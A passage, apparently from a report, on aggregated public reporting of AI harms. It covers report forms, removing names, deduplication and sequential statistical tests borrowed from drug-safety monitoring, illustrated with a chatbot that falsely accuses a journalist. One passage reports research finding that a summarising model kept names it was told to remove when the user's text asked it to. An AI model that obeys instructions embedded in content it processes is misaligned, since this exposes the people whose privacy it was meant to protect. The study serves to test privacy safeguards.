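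A news database does not meet this definition because it does not evaluate a particular system. A flaw-report scheme meets it only if someone combines the reports and acts on the results. Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no public AIR system for AI in mainstream use.

The choice of administrator affects what the system can achieve:

| Administrator | Example | Strength | Weakness |
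|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT | It knows when it changed the model, and can change it again | It can define the scope narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret |
| An organisation that uses the product | A hospital collects doctors' reports about an AI tool that writes up appointments | It can change how staff use the tool and put pressure on the developer | It doesn't control the model |
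| An outside body | A regulator or charity collects reports about a bank's loan model | It can use publicity or legal action | It knows little beyond what is in the reports, and its funding may run out |

An outside body has another advantage in cases of false accusation, because someone like Tarrow, who has never been the chatbot company's customer, has no particular reason to trust the company with proof of her criminal record. It may be best for an outside body to receive and verify the reports, then send each one to the developer with a deadline for a reply. The outside body would then have its own record of how many complaints the developer received.

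An outside body can start such a system without the developer's permission. The consumer group does so with a web form for reporting false claims this one chatbot has made about real people.

### A minimum report form

The evidence that Tarrow saved (the full conversation, date, version and settings) makes up only part of a good report. The group also has to know who is reporting, what they object to and what it may do with the information. Drawing on the existing systems, a minimum form could have these fields:

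| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Product and date, with the version if known | It ties the report to one system at one time |
| The prompt and the output, with a copy of the conversation | A tester can try to reproduce the output |
| The subject, and the reporter's connection to them | A neighbour can report on Tarrow's behalf without appearing to be a second victim |
| What is wrong, and how the subject could prove it | The subject supplies the ground truth |
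| The harm, and who suffered it | The professionals in the WeAudit study found this especially useful |
| What a correct output would look like | The answer often makes the objection clearer |
| Occupation, ethnicity or other group, if relevant | Analysts can check whether some groups fare worse |
| Where else the reporter has sent the complaint | It helps to identify duplicates |
| Separate permissions for contact, sharing with the developer and publication | Agreeing to one doesn't mean agreeing to the others |

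Only the first four should be compulsory. Dai and colleagues warn that people won't report if it takes too much effort, and someone who has just read that they are a convicted criminal may not want to fill in a questionnaire. The group can ask for the rest when it replies.

Some harms don't fit on a form designed for reporting a single output. Dai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has spent two weeks telling someone's partner that they are a "chosen one". The form needs space to describe events over time, and it should accept a report without a transcript, since the partner may not want to share one.

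A person who reports discrimination may not know which model was involved or have seen any of its output. An applicant refused by a bank can still give the bank's name, the date and the decision. The administrator then has to find out which system the bank used.

### Keeping names out of the database

A database of false accusations can spread the accusations further. The AI Incident Database's title for Bernklau's case contains his name and the word "crimes", and a chatbot that searches the web could use it to accuse him again. But press coverage may have helped Copilot describe him correctly as a victim. The subject should decide whether to be named, and may reasonably change their mind. On request, AJL will send people a copy of the data it holds about them or delete it.

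A tester needs the subject's name to repeat the question, so the group can't delete every name. It can give only a few people access to the original report and publish a version without names. If there are thousands of reports, it will probably want to use a language model to remove the names.

Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, found that this can go wrong. They collected about 12,000 real but unusual names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium. They then put each name into short texts that could be about either a person or a thing. One text began "I recently visited Italys" and continued with "She was as charming as always." Compared with common names, the models' recall fell by 20 to 40%. A selection of the results, averaged over the five kinds of name, shows the differences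 between models:

| Tool | Common names found | Ambiguous names found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 71% |
| Flair, an older name-finding program | 97% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | over 99% | 82% |

Newer models generally did better than older ones, and those released since will probably do better still. The researchers also chose names and sentences likely to cause errors, and 204 human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a sample of the ambiguous names. A typical report would be easier, but the models' errors fall disproportionately on people with rare names, who are also easier to identify if their name is missed.

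Reports about chatbots pose a further problem because they contain prompts. Pham and colleagues tested part of Clio, the system Anthropic uses to summarise what people do with its Claude models. Clio is instructed to leave out names, but in tests on simulated conversations, ambiguous names still appeared in 3.9% of summaries. When the user's text also included a request to keep the name intact, the figure rose to 18.2%, as if the request had been addressed to Clio. Similarly, a report that includes the prompt "Write about Ines Tarrow and spell her name correctly" could lead a model to keep her name when it is supposed to remove it.

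Unlike Clio, the group has a form with a separate field for the subject's name, so ordinary software can search the report for that exact name and obvious variants. A language model can then look for other people, such as the neighbour or the treasurer. A person should read the result before publication.

Removing names doesn't make a report anonymous. Many of Tarrow's readers would recognise a court reporter who covered a particular embezzlement trial in 2019. Rowe and colleagues published only summaries of the Reddit posts, so that nobody could find the originals by searching for their wording. Similarly, the group's public entry for Tarrow mentions only "a journalist" and "a financial crime".

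### Counting people, outputs and submissions

The neighbour and Tarrow both send in the same screenshot. The group links the two submissions and counts one output, because counting two would double the evidence for a single event. It keeps both submissions because they may show that two people saw the output independently, which is better evidence than one person seeing it.

Tarrow also submits the false answer she got herself. This is a second output about the same subject, so it adds evidence that the fault persists but doesn't add a victim. A report from another court reporter would add both evidence and a victim. The group needs separate totals for submissions, outputs and subjects, because a hundred submissions could concern a hundred victims or a single victim whose friends all sent reports.

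Matching reports by their wording is unreliable, because two people may describe the same output differently, and two reports drafted by the same AI may sound alike even if the events are unrelated. Comparing the subject, the date and the output itself is safer. The group should also look out for organised campaigns, in which many people submit complaints to damage a company they dislike.

In its first two months, the form receives 60 submissions. Fourteen report an output that somebody else has already reported, which leaves 46 distinct outputs. These concern 38 people, including 11 court reporters. That is a large number for such a small profession, though news of Tarrow's case may have spread quickly among her colleagues.

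## How many reports become a statistical signal

Eleven of the 38 people in the consumer group's first reports are court reporters. That looks like a lot for a small profession, but the group has nothing to compare the number with. It also wants to check again after every new report, and anyone who checks often enough will see a pattern produced by chance alone.

Drug regulators face a similar problem with reports of suspected side effects, such as those that VAERS collects for vaccines.

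### The proportional reporting ratio

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares how often a side effect appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of liver injury | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 20,000 |

If n₁ of the N₁ reports about drug A mention liver injury, and n₀ of the N₀ reports about other drugs do, then:

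PRR = (n₁ / N₁) / (n₀ / N₀) = (30 / 1,000) / (200 / 20,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

Liver injury makes up three times as large a share of the reports about drug A as of the reports about other drugs. A ratio based on very few reports could easily be this high by chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% interval:

exp(ln PRR ± 1.96 × √(1/n₁ − 1/N₁ + 1/n₀ − 1/N₀))

For drug A, the interval runs from about 2.1 to 4.4.

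Regulators and researchers then apply fixed thresholds. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, a study of serious skin reactions, counted a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2, the interval's lower end was above 1, and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and for drug A it is about 35.

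The choice of thresholds matters more than the choice of ratio, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). Low thresholds give staff too many false signals to review, and high ones delay or prevent the detection of real side effects. The agency prefers to limit false signals by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a higher ratio could miss a side effect whose risk the drug raises only modestly.

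Some evidence suggests that this kind of screening works. *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2010) describes an evaluation of the agency's statistical method. The method detected problems significantly earlier than routine monitoring in about 54% of the cases that involved a clinically important reaction.

### Why a high ratio does not measure risk

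The table for drug A would look the same whether 10,000 or ten million people had taken the drug. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that a database of reports leaves out people who took a drug and stayed well, so it can't be used to estimate risk properly. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* adds that these ratios can't establish causes either. The ratios are meant to suggest hypotheses for better studies to test.

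The PRR can change even when the danger stays the same. Suppose drug A had caused fewer headaches and rashes, so that the database contained only 500 reports about it, but still 30 about liver injury. The PRR would double to 6, although the drug would be no worse for the liver. Conversely, many reports of one side effect can hide another by lowering its PRR.

The European Medicines Agency notes that, in practice, the ratio correlates with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies. A high PRR is a good reason to read the individual reports and look for other data, which is what regulators do next.

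The consumer group can't calculate a PRR, because its form covers only one chatbot, so it has no reports about others to compare with. Its question is also different, because it already knows that the chatbot falsely accuses people and wants to find out whether the chatbot does this more to some people than to others.

### Comparing the reports with the reference population

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for turning reports into a statistical signal. Three of the four researchers later helped to propose aggregated individual reporting. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the reference population, which is everyone the system could have affected. For a vaccine, that is everyone who received it, and for a bank's loan model, it is everyone who applied.

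Let μ_G be the share of reports that come from group G, and μ_G⁰ the group's share of the reference population. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is:

μ_G ≤ β · μ_G⁰

The analyst chooses β, the degree of overrepresentation to tolerate. With β = 2, a group that makes up 5% of the population can supply up to 10% of the reports before the null hypothesis is false.

The first 38 people gave the consumer group the idea that the chatbot treats court reporters worse. The group can't use the same people to confirm it, so it sets their reports aside and starts a new count. This count covers only journalists, because the group can use a union's membership list as their reference population. The list shows that 5% of the country's journalists write mainly about crime. It has no separate entry for court reporters, so the group tests crime writers as a whole. The group counts each subject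 once, no matter how many people report the output.

The next 100 reports include 20 about crime writers, where the group would have expected five.

### From extra reports to extra risk

Crime writers' share of the reports is four times their share of the profession. They may suffer more false accusations than other journalists, or they may be more likely to report them.

Suppose there are 20,000 journalists, 1,000 of whom are crime writers, and the chatbot has falsely accused 400 of the 20,000. The 100 reports then come from one victim in four. If crime writers report at this average rate, their 20 reports represent 80 victims, which is 8% of crime writers, compared with 2% of all journalists. But if every falsely accused crime writer files a report, the 20 reports represent 20 victims, or 2% of crime writers, the same rate as for all journalists.

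The same reasoning works in general. Write R for a report and Y for a harm. By the rules of probability, a group's overrepresentation equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate:

μ_G / μ_G⁰ = Pr(R | G) / Pr(R)

The report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, is the number of reports divided by the number of harms. For the group and for the whole population, it is:

ρ_G = Pr(R | G) / Pr(Y | G) and ρ = Pr(R) / Pr(Y)

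Substituting these into the first equation gives:

μ_G / μ_G⁰ = (ρ_G / ρ) × RR_G

RR_G is the group's relative risk, Pr(Y | G) / Pr(Y). It compares the group with the average for the whole population, including the group itself. Now let b be the highest plausible value of ρ_G / ρ. A b of 1.25 means that the group sends at most 25% more reports per harm than average. If the overrepresentation is at least β, then:

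RR_G ≥ β / b

The analyst can't determine b from the reports alone, because they don't show which harms went unreported or which reports are mistaken. The analyst has to get b from outside evidence or assume a value. The statistical test can establish the β in this formula, but the conclusion about risk also depends on how accurate b is.

### The test as a bet

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate is designed for a single look at the data. If the group looked ten times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to about 19%, and with unlimited looks a false alarm would become practically certain. Testing only once, after a fixed number of reports, avoids this problem, but the chatbot may keep accusing people in the meantime.

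A sequential test allows the group to check after every report without raising the error rate. In the version that Dai and colleagues favour, an imaginary bettor tries to make money from the null hypothesis being false. The bettor starts with €1 and, before each report arrives, decides how much to stake on its coming from group G. The report then multiplies the bettor's capital by:

1 + λ · (x − β · μ_G⁰)

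Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The bettor must choose the stake λ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the report.

With β = 2, crime writers could supply up to 10% of the reports under the null hypothesis, so β · μ_G⁰ is 0.1. If the bettor always stakes 1, a report about a crime writer multiplies the capital by 1.9 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 10% of reports are about crime writers, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the game is fair. If the true share is lower, the bettor tends to lose.

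Suppose 1,000 bettors each start this fair game with €1 and stop if they reach €20. On average, their combined money at the end will be no more than the €1,000 they brought, so on average no more than 50 of them can reach €20. If a bettor does, either the null hypothesis is false or the bettor was lucky, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. This limit holds however long the game lasts, so analysts can check the capital after every report without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

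This result is called Ville's inequality, and *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) describes it as the sequential version of an older rule, Markov's inequality. Statisticians call the bettor's capital an e-value, which *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) defines as any quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), companies already use such methods to monitor online experiments, and medical researchers use them to update a meta-analysis as each new trial arrives.

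It is easier to add than to multiply, so the test keeps track of the logarithm of the capital, ω, which measures the evidence against the null hypothesis:

ωₜ = ωₜ₋₁ + ln(1 + λₜ · (xₜ − β · μ_G⁰))

The evidence, ω, starts at zero. The test flags the group when ω reaches ln(1/α), where α is the error rate the analyst will accept. For α = 0.05, the threshold is ln 20, or about 3.00.

### The result for crime writers

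The consumer group chose β = 2 and a fixed stake of 1 before it began the new count. After 100 reports, 20 of them about crime writers, the evidence is:

ω = 20 × ln 1.9 + 80 × ln 0.9 = 12.84 − 8.43 = 4.41

This is above 3.00, so the test flags crime writers. Equivalently, the bettor has turned €1 into about €82. If one in five reports had been about a crime writer from the start, the evidence would have crossed the threshold after about 68 reports, and the group could have stopped there.

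The test has established that crime writers are overrepresented by a factor of more than 2. What this means for their risk depends on b:

- If b = 1.25, their relative risk is at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6, so the chatbot falsely accuses crime writers at least 60% more often than the average journalist.
- If b = 2, the lower limit is 2 / 2 = 1, so the flag does not show any excess risk.

A crime writer may well be twice as likely as other journalists to report a false accusation, particularly if colleagues have been talking about Tarrow's case.

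The 1.6 is a lower limit. The best single estimate starts from the observed overrepresentation of 4, which gives a relative risk of 3.2 if crime writers send 25% more reports per harm. The group can also rerun the test on the same reports with a higher β, because a result that holds at one threshold also holds at every lower one. With β = 2.5, the evidence is only 1.89, so the reports don't yet show overrepresentation by that much.

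### Choosing the stake and testing many groups

A fixed stake of 1 suits this example because, if the true share of reports about crime writers is about 20%, no permitted stake does better on average. Using this stake amounts to comparing the hypothesis that the share is 19% with the hypothesis that it is 10%. With a fixed stake like this, the method is a version of the sequential probability ratio test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

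Usually the analyst doesn't know the true share in advance. Dai and colleagues therefore start the stake at 0 and adjust it after every report:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + 2.22 · zₜ / (1 + z₁² + … + zₜ²)

zₜ = (xₜ − β · μ_G⁰) / (1 + λₜ · (xₜ − β · μ_G⁰))

If the result is below 0, the stake becomes 0, and if it is above 1, the stake becomes 1. In the crime-writer test, a first report about a crime writer would move the stake from 0 to 1, while a first report about anyone else would leave it at 0. Later reports move the stake less and less because the sum in the denominator keeps growing. The adjustment uses only past reports, so the game remains fair.

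The consumer group tested one kind of journalist. If it had also tested other kinds, such as sports writers and political correspondents, a false alarm would have been more likely. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the permitted error rate α by the number of groups, which raises the threshold to ln(number of groups / α). For ten groups and α = 0.05, the threshold is ln 200, or 5.30, and the evidence of 4.41 would not reach it.

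The group would then need more reports, though not ten times as many. If a fifth of reports continued to be about crime writers, the evidence would grow by about 0.044 per report. Reaching the threshold for ten groups would take about 120 reports, compared with 68 for one group and about 172 for a hundred.

Group size matters much more. Suppose crime writers were only 0.5% of journalists and 2% of reports, still four times their expected share. Testing that group alone would take about 765 reports instead of 68. The method therefore finds large groups first, and members of a small minority may wait a long time for a signal, even if they suffer just as badly.

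E-values also make it easy to combine evidence from several organisations. If two charities collect separate reports about the same chatbot and test the same null hypothesis, they can multiply their e-values, so 5 and 8 become 40. If the same people may have reported to both, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* recommends averaging the e-values instead, which is safer and gives 6.5.

### A simpler test that counts reports

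Dai and colleagues also tried a sequential Z-test. It counts the reports from a group and flags the group when the count passes a threshold that rises over time:

θₜ = t · β · μ_G⁰ + C · √(2.07 · t · ln(number of groups × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

The first term is the highest number of reports expected under the null hypothesis after t reports. The rest allows for chance and for repeated checking. With C = ½, the error rate is guaranteed for any number of reports. A smaller value, C = √(β · μ_G⁰ · (1 − β · μ_G⁰)), makes the test faster, but the guarantee then holds only as the number of reports becomes very large.

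In the crime-writer example, the guaranteed version would require 30 of the 100 reports to be about crime writers, and the faster version would require 22, so 20 reports would not be enough for either to flag them.

### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on real reports from the early months of the COVID-19 vaccination campaign in the United States. The vaccines slightly raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Doctors first noticed scattered cases in 2021, and researchers only later identified young men as the worst affected group.

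The researchers ran the tests on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order the reports arrived. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and used vaccination figures to estimate each group's share of the vaccinated population. They allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm.

With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. The guaranteed counting test needed 69 reports, and the faster version needed 34. The betting test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Most of these boys could not have been flagged much earlier, because the United States did not authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until that month. Raising β to 3 delayed the flag for young men by just 19 reports, which suggests that they were heavily overrepresented.

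The researchers chose β by assuming that, in any group, people who did not have myocarditis would report it at no more than twice the average reporting rate for the population. If so, mistaken reports alone could not push a group's overrepresentation above 2, and a group that exceeded 2 must include some real cases. This would not show that the vaccine caused them, because young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine. Regulators would still have had to compare the number of cases with the usual rate.

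The early date is also partly due to hindsight, because someone in early 2021 would have had to pick out myocarditis from all the other symptoms in VAERS, although the doctors' case reports might have prompted this. The date also depended partly on the chance order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the betting test flagged a group by the hundredth report in only about 80 of them, the guaranteed counting test in about 20, and the faster version in all 100.

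### Mortgage refusals

The second experiment is closer to a case in which people complain about a biased model. It used US mortgage applications from 2019, in which the news organisation The Markup had already found large racial disparities. Dai and colleagues selected about 183,000 applications that three large lenders had refused. They sorted the applicants by race, sex and age into 115 groups.

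The researchers counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a "healthy" debt-to-income ratio, meaning their debts were low relative to their income. Nobody had complained, so the researchers simulated reports under three patterns. In the first, every refused applicant reported. In the second, the share who reported fell from 90% of those with a healthy ratio to 10% of those in the worst category. The third reversed this, so only 10% of the applicants who counted as harmed reported.

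They ran each test on 100 random orders of the reports, again with a 10% error rate. The betting test needed the following number of reports, on average, to flag its first group:

| β | Healthier applicants report more | Every refused applicant reports | Less healthy applicants report more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

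The groups it flagged really were worse off, with an average relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98, depending on β and on who reported. But the number of reports needed to flag a group grew steeply as β approached the true disparity. At β = 1.8, when healthier applicants reported more, one run in 100 had still not flagged any group after 40,000 reports.

The guaranteed counting test did much worse. At the same setting, it failed to flag any group within 40,000 reports in all 100 runs. When every refused applicant reported, it failed in 24 of 100 runs. Its lowest average was 1,065 reports, at β = 1.2, and a charity with a web form might take years to collect that many.

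The faster counting test had the opposite problem. With β = 1.6 and less healthy applicants reporting more, it flagged a group after an average of 271 reports, but the average relative risk of the flagged groups was 1.05. Most or all of the apparent disparity came from differences in who reported. The theory allows for this, because the highest value of ρ_G / ρ under that reporting pattern was 2.7, and 1.6 / 2.7 is well below 1.

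The ratio varied even when every refused applicant reported, and it reached 2.3 for one group. Many of these reports came from people whose finances were not healthy and who therefore didn't count as harmed. Groups with more of these people sent more reports per real harm, so equal willingness to report did not make b equal to 1.

This gives the consumer group another reason to verify each report before counting it. If someone had checked the simulated applicants' finances and kept only the financially healthy applicants, b would have been 1 under all three patterns, because the chance of reporting depended only on financial health. Checking would not have helped if, for example, older applicants had been less likely to complain than younger ones with equally healthy finances.

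The experiment measures disparities in refusals, which do not prove discrimination. Lenders also consider things like credit history, which the definition of harm ignored. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it, so that an early flag can prompt an investigation while further reports show how serious the problem is.

### Why one person is not a group

None of this can show that the chatbot treats Ines Tarrow worse than other people. If she counts once, she is one of the 100 subjects and one of 20,000 journalists, so she is overrepresented by a factor of 200, as is everyone else who reported.

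Counting Tarrow's repeat submissions would not help. If the group tested all 20,000 journalists individually with the same β and stake, a journalist would need 19 submissions to cross the corrected threshold. Anyone who sent 19 complaints would get a flag, whatever the chatbot had done. The evidence about Tarrow has to come from asking the chatbot repeated questions and comparing its answers with those for other names. Her complaint doesn't need a statistical signal, because she can prove that the accusation is false.

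Reports can be grouped by traits that several subjects share, including non-demographic ones such as writing about crime. Dai and colleagues give the example of a batch of medicine, whose overrepresentation in reports could reveal a manufacturing fault. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a model version. If one version handles 30% of conversations but accounts for 60% of the reports, it may have introduced a fault.

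Analysts can also pool reports by type of failure. Dai and colleagues, in their work on aggregated individual reporting, mention a hospital system that did this with doctors' feedback on an AI tool that writes up appointments. It grouped the comments after collecting them to find kinds of error that could endanger patients, and did not use a sequential test. If somebody built a database covering many chatbots, analysts could calculate a PRR, with one chatbot in place of drug A and false criminal accusations in place of liver injury.

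The categories have to be neither too broad nor too narrow. "Factual error" would group the false claim that Tarrow was convicted with wrong dates, but "says a court reporter embezzled money in 2019" might fit only her case. A category such as "attributes a defendant's crime to someone who wrote about the trial" would be more useful. The European Medicines Agency gets good results from using the second most detailed level of its dictionary of symptoms.

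The group needs to know how common its chosen trait is in the reference population, because a small mistake can change the result. If crime writers are 6% of journalists instead of 5%, the evidence from the same 100 reports falls from 4.41 to 2.40, below the threshold. The union's list could easily be wrong by that much, since it leaves out non-members and may put a reporter who covers both crime and politics under politics.

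For most chatbots, no such list exists. Anyone whose name a user might type in could be affected, including people who have never used a chatbot. An outside body doesn't know how often users ask about each kind of person or how many conversations each version handles, and public complaints don't supply those numbers. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit in which posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Without usage data, nobody could tell from the posts how common such use was.

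The tests also assume that, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of the next report coming from a given group always stays below the hypothesis's limit. A newspaper article about Tarrow could break that assumption by prompting a dozen crime writers to file reports within a week. In a later workshop paper, Dai and colleagues were still working on how to model this kind of behaviour.

Even a correct flag doesn't explain why crime writers are falsely accused more often. The chatbot may be more likely to make a mistake when a user asks about a crime writer. Or it may make mistakes equally often about everyone, but users ask about crime writers more because their names appear in the news. The risk to each crime writer is higher in both cases, but only the first points to a fault specific to crime writers. The company could use its logs to distinguish the two by comparing the number of false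 accusations per question for crime writers and for other journalists.

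## Who reports, who does not, and how to correct for it

The consumer group's finding about crime writers depends on b, its assumed upper limit on how much more readily crime writers report than other people do. To choose that limit sensibly, the group has to find out where reports get lost.

A harm passes through five filters before anyone counts it. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 1,000 people, and the filters work like this (the percentages are only illustrative):

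| Filter | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The subject learns of the accusation | 10% | 100 |
| The subject recognises it as a fault in the system | 80% | 80 |
| The subject knows where to report it | 50% | 40 |
| The subject dares to report it and takes the trouble | 50% | 20 |
| Whoever receives the report believes it | 90% | 18 |

The first filter alone removes 900 people. It can also make groups appear to differ when they do not. If journalists look themselves up more often than bus drivers do, and so discover twice the share of false claims about them, they will send twice as many reports per harm, even if both groups are equally willing to complain.

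### The subject who never finds out

A false claim about someone usually does its damage when another person, such as an employer or a neighbour, reads it. The musician Ashley MacIsaac knew why he had lost one concert because the organisers told him. In Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, he speculated that the same misinformation had already lost him a concert in Mexico. He also worried that a border officer might have seen it and put him in jail.

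Shorter forms and better publicity do not help people who never learn of the output. Somebody has to test the model on their behalf, or whoever acted on the output has to tell them.

Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women in road crashes, separates cases in which the patient never seeks care from those in which a doctor treats the patient but doesn't notify the authorities. It also cites a French study of 59,714 road casualties, of which the police recorded 37.7%. In Hyderabad, only 2.3% of non-fatal injuries treated in outpatient clinics were reported to the police. Researchers could calculate these figures because they had medical records to compare with the police records. For false accusations by a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to medical records is the company's logs.

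### Why people who know about a harm stay silent

The best evidence on the later filters comes from drug safety. Even trained staff may not recognise a side effect. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 43 of the 55 health professionals who had never reported one said they would have if they had noticed any. Some may have seen none, but it seems unlikely that this was true of all 43. A person whose loan application fails has much less information to judge from than a nurse with a patient.

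Others don't report because they don't know enough to do so. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of patients and found that the most common reason for not reporting was ignorance, which included not recognising a reaction and not knowing that patients could report one. Between 11% and 73% of patients gave such reasons, depending on the study. Some patients did not report because their doctors had played down the problem, and others because they had heard nothing back about earlier reports.

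In all three studies that found a link with education, better-educated people were more likely to report. One study each found the same for people with higher incomes and for people in cities. A reporting system for AI may well have a similar bias, and a group of journalists is an extreme case, since its members write and check facts for a living.

Fear is harder to measure, but the self-audit tool LMP2 provides some evidence. Phone numbers and medical conditions were among people's greatest worries, yet fewer than 3% of the tool's users chose to test them. Each user picked three of 50 features, so about 6% would have tested each one if they had chosen at random. Staufer and colleagues conclude that people avoided the sensitive items when the list also offered harmless ones such as hair colour.

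People have good reason to avoid testing their phone numbers, because a test means typing the number into a website and sending part of it to an AI company. But this avoidance leaves the least evidence about the most dangerous disclosures. If a collection of self-audits contains very few leaked phone numbers, that may be because hardly anyone looked for them.

### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug reactions from 12 countries. According to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

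Even severe harms can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. There were 674 episodes over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

These figures show that most harms can go uncounted even in a mature system with professional reporters. They don't give a multiplier for reports about a chatbot. Ten reports represent about 56 harms if 82% of harms go unreported, but 500 if 98% do.

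### What duplicate reports reveal

City governments also depend on reports from the public. If New York's parks department hears about few damaged trees in Queens, either Queens has few damaged trees or its residents don't report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to tell these explanations apart without an independent count of damaged trees.

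The first report of a fallen tree shows that the tree is there. After that, the number of further reports depends on how readily people report, not on how many trees have fallen. The reporting rate λ is therefore:

λ = (M₁ + M₂ + …) / (T₁ + T₂ + …)

M is the number of reports about each incident after the first, and T is the time from the first report until the analyst stops counting, for example when an inspector arrives. M excludes the first report because an incident without one would never have entered the data. The consumer group left the neighbour's screenshot out of its test runs for a similar reason.

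Suppose three false search summaries stay online for 30, 20 and 30 days after their first reports and receive three, zero and one further reports. That is four reports in 80 days, or one every 20 days. If reports arrive independently and at a constant rate, the average wait for a first report is also 20 days. A summary online for only 20 days then has a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of disappearing before anyone reports it.

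Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. They had to treat about two thirds of incidents as attracting no further reports, so real reporting is less regular than in my three summaries.

 The estimated delays still differed greatly between boroughs:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
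| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111 days | 221 days |

Reporting rates for similar incidents differed up to threefold between smaller areas. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported faster. Liu and colleagues checked the method against storms, whose dates they knew.

The method needs several witnesses who report independently. It works for potholes but not for bed bugs in a flat, because the few people who know about them are likely to talk to each other. An answer in a private chat is more like the bed bugs. A search summary that thousands of people see is closer to a pothole, although the summary may change from one search to the next. Tarrow and her neighbour would not count as independent witnesses, because the neighbour sent her the screenshot.

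### When there are too many reports

Publicity can multiply reports even if every one of them is true. An article about Tarrow, for example, could prompt more crime writers to look themselves up and so pass the first filter.

News databases have a similar bias on a larger scale. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that they over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

Other reports are wrong. Someone may blame a chatbot for a claim that came from an ordinary web page, or name the wrong chatbot. Dai and colleagues also worry about people who try to manipulate the system and about "review bombing", in which many people post hostile reviews at once. AI makes such campaigns easier, because one person can use it to generate hundreds of complaints with different names, details and writing styles. Rejecting AI-written reports automatically would be a poor solution, since honest people also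 use AI to help them write.

The usual defences against fake or coordinated reports can exclude the people who most need to report. An identity check stops some fake complaints, but it may also deter a woman whose address a chatbot has given to a violent former partner. A limit of one report per account slows a coordinated campaign but also prevents a union from reporting on behalf of 30 members.

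Discarding unusual reports causes a similar problem. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers several auditors who pool their results about one model. Methods that protect the pool from false data typically discard results far from the majority's. Honest auditors who test unusual populations also get unusual results, so these methods discard the data that made the pool representative.

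It is better to accept reports freely and be strict about what counts as evidence. The consumer group already counts each subject once, which limits the effect of a campaign. It can also accept anonymous reports but leave them out of the statistics until it has verified them. A trusted organisation, such as a women's refuge, could confirm that a person exists without revealing her name. This takes more staff time than an automatic block, but it doesn't turn away people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

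### More harm, more use or more attention

Changes in reporting can also be mistaken for changes in danger. Between 1998 and 2005, reports of serious drug reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Wider use can't explain the whole increase, but the figures don't show whether treatment became more dangerous or people became more willing to report.

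Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the three things that a raw count mixes together:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reports per harm

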